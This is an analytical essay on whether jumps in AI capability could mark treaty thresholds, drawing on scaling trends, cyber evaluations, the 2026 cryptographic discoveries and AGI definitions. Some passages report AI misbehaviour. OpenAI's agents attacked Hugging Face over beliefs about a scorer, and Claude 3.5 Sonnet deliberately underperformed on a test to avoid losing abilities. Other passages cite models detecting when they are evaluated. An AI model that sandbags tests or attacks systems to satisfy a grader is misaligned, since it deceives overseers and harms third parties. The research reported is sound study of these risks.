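Purpose was again hard to determine when Hugging Face investigated the break-in. The company first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted the irony of an American company using a Chinese model to defend itself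 against another American company's agents.

The filters had access to everything that Hugging Face sent them and still misclassified its purpose. A rival government trying to work out what an AI system is for would usually have much less information. Suppose that China found American code hidden inside one of its AI data centers. The same hidden access could be the first step in counting chips, watching for dangerous experiments or preparing for sabotage, which some strategists have proposed as a way to deter an AI race.

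Uranium enrichment also has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 percent. Any exact limit between the two is somewhat arbitrary, yet a country with a stock of 90 percent uranium would struggle to explain it as fuel for an ordinary power station. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the ability to find flaws in software. A spy or saboteur could use the same flaw that a model finds for a company to repair, and a higher score on a test of that skill would not show whom the model will help.

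## Does AI capability advance smoothly or in jumps?

If AI capability rose in large jumps, the gaps might serve as firebreaks, though of a different kind from the nuclear one, which did not depend on the size of the explosion. Suppose the best models could do an hour's work unaided one month and a year's work the next. Two governments could agree to stop before that jump without arguing about the exact capability level.

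A discontinuity is a jump much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Growth can be very fast without being discontinuous, as long as it follows that trend.

The claim that AI progress is smooth means here that some underlying measure of capability rises without large jumps. It doesn't imply that progress is slow or that its practical effects will arrive gradually, though people who call progress smooth sometimes mean one of these. A bath can fill quickly at a steady rate and still overflow suddenly.

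### The evidence for steady progress

The smoothest curves in AI come from measurements of how well language models predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They found that loss follows a power law. If C is the computing power used in training, then

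loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a practical use of such a curve. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

But a government cares about what a model can do, and nobody can tell from an 11 percent fall in loss whether a model has learned to break into a power company.

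METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs to complete various software tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate changes with task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Task length refers to the person's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

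METR (2026) estimated in January that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. Growth has sped up, but the chart curves upward without an obvious step.

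The chart's doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons of individual models are much less reliable. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

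A noisy measure can hide a jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at the November rate. If a new model had been six months ahead of the trend, METR could easily have missed it.

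Equal steps on METR's scale may also represent unequal gains in capability, so progress that looks steady on it could be uneven on another reasonable scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Lengthening an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

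### A step in 2024?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of capability. Indices of this kind usually rest on a simple statistical model. In one that Epoch AI built for mathematics, the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a = 1, a model whose ability is 4 points below the difficulty answers correctly about 2 percent of the time. This rises to 12 percent at 2 points below, 88 percent at 2 points above, and 98 percent at 4 points above. So ability can rise at a constant rate while the score on any one question stays near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens out.

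Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models' results. On every measure except the WeirdML index, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

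This is the best evidence for a general jump in the recent record, but it has weaknesses. Several curves without a step predicted nearly as well. Developers also changed other things in the same few months, such as how much computing power a model could use while answering, so the two groups of models do not divide cleanly. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not concentrated on, but Epoch AI also had little WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

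Making models bigger did not produce a comparable step in the following year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that developers had greatly expanded one kind of training and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in capability. METR's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days the year before to around 135 days that year.

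### Two tests that models suddenly passed

Progress on a single test can look like a jump. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November.

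Those are the scores on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and its score rose to 99.9 percent. The gap was wider at medium effort, where the model scored 38.6 percent on the standard setup and 98.4 percent with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra also got its perfect score with the adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Scores certainly rose steeply between March and September, but the size of the rise depended heavily on elicitation.

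The other striking case is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building one called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

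*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 between the two models, and the median cost from $429 to $168. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

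The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other cyber tasks. In its results, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the change looks much less abrupt.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Never succeeded | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
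| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

An official who looked only at Zero Energy would think that OpenAI had gone from no ability to full mastery in one step. Scores on the elite challenges did not change, however, and most of the others roughly doubled. The table shows no single jump across all the tests, although its difficulty levels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

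The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months the following February. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond the faster trend. AISI has had trouble telling whether they mark a new trend or a one-time jump, which look the same until later models arrive.

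### How steady improvement produces sudden success

Models can improve smoothly on a capability index and still start passing a particular task suddenly. If a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of completing the task is p^100.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
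| 99.9% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the model improves by about five percentage points on single steps, but goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on the whole task. Both tests are valid, though an engineer looking for the trend would prefer the single-step test, and the owner of a network under attack would care more about the whole-task test.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's older ranges, offers a real example of how an increase in average progress can take models from never finishing a task to sometimes finishing it. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

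The simple formula does not fit these results exactly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended an attempt, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of the time, and one averaging 22 steps about 46 percent. The models actually finished zero and 30 percent of the time. The gap could be chance, since there were so few attempts, or the later steps may have been harder.

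Steps are not independent in practice either. An agent can notice and correct a mistake, which raises its chances of success, but it can also build on the mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than the arithmetic predicts. For a long chain of steps, going from 1 percent success to 62.7 percent takes about a tenfold cut in the error rate per step. If a model fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its time horizon doubles each time that error rate halves. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. At the November pace, a tenfold cut would take about a year, but on ARC-AGI-3 it took roughly half that time.

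This comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple success rates. Still, it suggests that compounding explains much of the rise but not all of it. Models probably also improved faster at unfamiliar games than at METR's software tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden gains in ability when models were much weaker. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did far better. If abilities appeared this way, a developer could build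 a model with dangerous abilities without any warning from the previous model's results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created the jumps. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, just as one wrong step fails the 100-step task. When they instead counted how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, the same models improved gradually. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match. They produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models as well by scoring them more harshly.

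Wei and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that on some tasks the loss was improving even while accuracy was no better than chance.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but partial credit is not always the right measure. For example, a bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that even with a continuous score, models performed no better than chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level.

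In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the two positions. They trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, one for models that learned the task and one for models that did not. The chance that a model learned the task changed gradually with its size. Training only one model at each size can therefore make a gradual improvement in the odds look like a sudden breakthrough.

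By 2026, the argument was less about model size than about new training methods and the gap between one release and the next. A jump on one test is still weak evidence of a jump in general ability, although the specific ability it measures may be what matters to a victim.

### How rare were large jumps in the past?

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, meaning single events that advanced some measure by as much as a century of progress at the earlier rate. In *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), Grace reported ten clear cases and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

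The researchers found only ten cases in several thousand years, even though they looked where they or others suspected a jump. A random selection of technologies would probably have turned up fewer. But many old trends left too few records for anyone to notice a jump. The survey gives a reason to doubt any particular prediction of a large discontinuity in AI, though not a strong one, since AI might be unusual.

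Nuclear weapons, the technology behind the original firebreak, are among the ten. AI Impacts estimated that the first of them made about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. But it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

### Could automated research produce a real break?

All these trends come from a period when people did most AI research. Under recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, and each improvement would speed up the next.

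Some people expect AI progress to look like an explosion because each advance could speed up the research that leads to the next. Suppose the next big advance takes 12 months, and each advance doubles the speed of research. The one after it takes 6 months, the next takes 3, and so on, so any number of advances would fit within 24 months. But if each advance is also twice as hard as the last, the extra speed cancels out and every one takes 12 months. The disagreement is largely about whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Shortages of computing power, or experiments that take time to run, could also slow progress.

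In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on confidential data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it from growing.

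The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward because of the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, the group member who expected it soonest gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.

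The same data may show a jump as well as an acceleration. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspected a substantial jump with Mythos, the company's largest family of models, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a steeper slope fitted quite well. METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

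Evidence from ordinary work suggests less dramatic progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. By his calculation, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

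METR found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. None of the designs was good enough. Research depends on this kind of judgment, so a lack of it might be what holds automation back, but the best designs went from clearly below the required standard to borderline in a year.

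Automated research is the most plausible source of a real break in the trend. So far, the main evidence is of faster progress, and a doubling of the rate makes the trend steeper without creating a jump. Even runaway self-improvement would pass through every level of capability, though very quickly. Two governments would have less time to agree on where to stop, and no clearer place to stop. A ban on self-improvement is a different proposal because it would limit what developers do, not how capable their systems can be.

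### Would both rivals see the same jump?

A jump could serve as a firebreak only if the United States and China both recognized it and agreed on where it occurred. The record gives little reason to expect that. GPT-6 Astra showed a total advance over GPT-5.6 Sol on one cyber test but no visible advance on another, and its score on unfamiliar games depended on what the testers let it remember. Even if both governments published every result, each would have a reason to favor the tests that put its own models below the threshold and its rival's above it.

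Outside observers would not see every result, because much of the evidence for a jump at Anthropic is confidential. Even a developer may not know at first what its own model can do.

The arrival of reasoning models is probably the closest thing to a shared jump so far. It showed up on most of Epoch AI's measures and at companies in both the United States and China. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong rival the following January. By the time Epoch AI published its comparison of the curves in April 2026, developers in both countries had been building on the new method for more than a year.

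## What if a jump is seen only after it has happened?

On October 9, 2006, North Korea exploded a small nuclear device, its first. Seismometers in other countries registered the shock within hours, and a week later the US director of national intelligence announced that air samples contained radioactive debris. Governments that distrusted North Korea and each other could all agree that it had carried out a nuclear test and on what day.

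A country can hide nuclear weapons if it does not test them. South Africa secretly built six and admitted it only in 1993, after taking them apart. But the South African government knew all along that it had them, so it could have kept a promise not to build any. An AI developer, however, may train a model with a dangerous ability and not find out for months, so it could cross a line that it meant to respect.

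### Why people find out late

A test stops being informative once a model passes nearly all of it. After GPT-6 Astra with an adapter got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, those games could hardly show how much better a later model was.

A test can also leave out the ability that turns out to matter. Human Progress, a website about technological and social progress, notes that in earlier tests language models seemed unable to match people at cryptographic research, the study of making and breaking codes. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, that was 200 to 1,000 times faster than any attack people had found. The attack did not work on the full cipher, so it put nobody's data at risk. But anyone relying on the earlier tests would have badly underestimated the model.

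Better elicitation can bring out abilities in a model already in use. Anthropic had already launched Mythos Preview when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced what its researchers had done with the model. Besides the AES result, the model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours. The model could probably have done the same work at launch if someone had asked it the right question and given it that much time.

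Checking a result can take time too. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES speedup is harder to confirm. A government could therefore prove to a rival that it had some abilities by demonstrating them, but it couldn't prove the absence of an ability this way.

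Developers also keep stronger models to themselves, at least for a while. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cyber abilities at first. Outsiders who tested the public version would have measured weaker abilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has kept much of this scrutiny quiet. A Chinese analyst who studied only the models on sale would not know how far those models lagged behind the best American systems.

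A score is harder to interpret if the model can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

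A test can understate a model's capability if the model does worse on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it find a document warning that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored above 50 percent. It got 34 percent right, against 99 percent when the document gave it a reason to do well. That model is old now, and the setup was contrived. Still, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because of what they believed about an automated scorer, so beliefs about a test can affect newer models' behavior too.

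### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The most important case so far began while developers were testing unreleased models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, but they named no algorithm and withheld the exact dates of discovery.

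Outsiders have had to piece the dates together. VandeHei gives the earliest ones, and most of the dates for the pauses come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks begin between AI companies and the US government |
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes the HAWK and AES results, which threaten no system in use |
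| October | Anthropic pauses cryptography research at the NSA's request |
| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill |
| November 30 | The Information, a news outlet, reports a pause at OpenAI |
| December 2 | The government tells the public that AI companies have found weaknesses |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA was behind the pauses |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their statement |

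The government therefore knew that something was coming roughly two to five months before the public did. It is less clear when the government learned of the specific weaknesses, because the companies may at first have reported only that their models were advancing faster than expected.

Even if China had seen everything, the two governments might not have agreed on when American AI crossed a line. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. AI might have crossed the line when a model found a weakness, or when researchers realized what a large computer could do with it. It might not cross the line until someone reads a protected message. The NSA and two other US bodies said on December 2 that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. In a separate notice that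 day, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether someone had broken an agreement.

Until the end of November, a Chinese analyst without a source inside the companies or the US government would have had little evidence. The July results were a useful hint, since they showed that an American model could do original code-breaking research. The pauses revealed almost nothing, because a company that has stopped work looks much like one that has found nothing worth publishing when seen from outside.

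News of the government's warning spread quickly. *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (Beijing Daily, 2026) had reported it to Chinese readers by early afternoon on December 3, Beijing time. The government could hardly tell defenders what to replace without also giving rivals clues to the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one cryptographer used that list to infer which family of methods was probably affected.

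China might find such weaknesses for itself. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China collected 556 security findings about proposed new Chinese encryption standards. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses and rated 25 of those critical. A model from the company Z.AI helped find 56 of the 63. The proposals were experimental, and an untried design is usually easier to break than one that has survived decades of attack. The results show that Chinese models are useful for this work, but not that they can match the American discoveries.

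Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, the United States had access to them before AI found them.

Finding out late does lasting harm in this case. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. New encryption will protect future messages but not those that adversaries have already copied.

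### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Fear of a danger may not be enough for rivals to avoid it if they don't know where it begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in an experiment designed with climate change in mind. Most groups avoided a shared loss when they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain where the threshold was.

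Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the tipping point's location was. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid five cents to each of the ten members, whoever bought it. But if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

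In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew the number at random from a range centered on 150, after the students had made their choices. Before buying, the students told each other how many chips they meant to buy, but they were free to buy a different number.

The width of the range mattered because of what one more chip was worth to the person buying it. A €1 chip returned five cents to its buyer, so its real cost was 95 cents. If the range was W chips wide, one more chip within it cut the chance of losing €15 by 1/W, which was worth €15/W. Buying the chip therefore paid only if

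15/W ≥ 0.95, or W ≤ 15.8.

When the range was 10 chips wide, that chip was worth €1.50 to its buyer. When the range was 20 chips wide, the chip was worth only €0.75 to its buyer, though still €8 to the ten students together. Cooperation failed somewhere between those two widths, as the theory had predicted.

| Chips the group needed | Groups that bought enough to be sure | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
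|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six less careful groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the last three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was about 7 percent.

In some ways the students had an easier problem than the United States and China. They would all suffer the same loss, and none could gain by crossing the threshold first, whereas a country racing to build more capable AI may expect to gain a great deal. The students also knew the range and the odds, but governments would argue about both. Having two players instead of ten would not help by itself, because the number of players does not appear in the condition for W.

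Other differences favor governments. The students played for money only once, so nobody could punish a broken pledge, while governments deal with each other for years. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries need to enforce cooperation themselves when a threshold is too uncertain to deter people. They point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. But a country can impose such penalties only for a breach it has noticed.

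The size of the loss also matters. If each student had stood to lose €150, the limit on W would have been about 158 chips, and the theory would have allowed cooperation even in the widest range. Two governments that each thought a dangerous AI system would ruin their own country might therefore cooperate despite a lot of uncertainty about which system that would be. Even a vague danger may help them cooperate, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes evidence that groups cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

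### Stopping before the line

Governments could allow for late discovery by drawing the line below the dangerous level. Suppose the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, and people usually notice a dangerous ability six months after a model gains it. Task length would roughly triple in that time, so the line would have to sit at about a third of the dangerous level. This approach assumes that someone knows the dangerous level. It also gives up the advantage of an obvious stopping place, since a third is no more obvious than a quarter or a half.

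The experiment suggests that people are reluctant to be that cautious. In the version with the widest range, a group could be sure of avoiding the loss only if every student bought the full 20 chips. Two of the 100 students who played that version bought all 20.

Another approach is to treat an ability as present until tests can rule it out. The NSA's request for a pause was similar, because it came before anyone had broken encryption. How well this works depends on how often testers can clear a harmless model. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and testers cannot rule it out for 20 percent of the other 95. The rule would stop 24 models, 19 of them harmless. If tests became so unreliable that they could not clear any model, the rule would stop all 100 and would in effect be a ban on new models, even if that was not the intent.

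Alarms can do harm even when the danger is real. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low on December 3, after the warnings about encryption. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) thought many people had heard a much more alarming message than the government gave. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the confusion led experts to urge calm. Soghoian worries that companies will now replace their encryption in a panic, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems down. If a few similar warnings turned out to be mistaken, people would probably respond more slowly to the next one.

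### Why a rival might not follow

A precautionary pause shrinks the leading country's lead. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of cryptography research, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause that long on all frontier AI research might have used up two-thirds of the American lead, but this one did not because work on other subjects continued.

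China had little reason to pause its own research, because Washington had kept its companies' pauses secret. Telling Beijing in October would have revealed that American models had found something important, two months before the public warning to defenders. Secrecy may well have been the right choice for protecting encryption, but it ruled out tacit bargaining, in which each side holds back because it sees the other doing the same.

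Beijing might not have seen the pause as restraint anyway. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. According to Reuters' sources, the rules the agency is considering would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to keep the discoveries for itself. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

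Defensive precautions do not depend on what a rival does in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This will make them safer even if China keeps looking for the same weaknesses.

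## Can artificial general intelligence or superintelligence serve as a treaty threshold?

Governments that wanted to stop AI at some level of capability could use an existing term for it, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Both sound like differences in kind, and "no superintelligence" is almost as short as "no gas". Both terms are also familiar, in Beijing as well as Washington, to people who could not explain a time horizon.

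People who agree on little else can also unite around these terms. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That description is clear enough for a petition, but two governments observing a limit would have to decide whether each new model met it, which the signers did not have to do.

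### What would an inspector check?

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, an inspector would need a list of jobs and a way of comparing the system with the people who do them, and the charter provides neither. The result could depend on which jobs are listed. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Both figures are below half, so a system that works only through a computer would probably fail if the list covered the whole economy, however capable it was, but might pass if the list covered only computer work.

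The charter also promises that if another safety-minded project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's executives could honestly disagree with everyone else about whether that condition had been met, because it requires a forecast of whether the project will build AGI, a term that is already hard to apply.

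*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tries to be more exact by ranking general systems against people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult, and higher levels match the top 10 percent and then the top 1 percent. A system that beats everyone is a superintelligence. The paper places the ChatGPT of 2023 at the Emerging level and suggests that Competent is closest to what many people had meant by AGI. An inspector could use these percentiles, but would first have to choose the tasks and test many skilled adults, because the paper does not provide a finished set of tests.

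*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing, and long-term memory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

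The total score does not show how a model's abilities differ. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A model that was perfect at everything except storing long-term memories would score 90, as would a model that got 9 out of 10 on every ability. A treaty that forbade only a score of 100 would permit both, even though the first might be much better at breaking codes.

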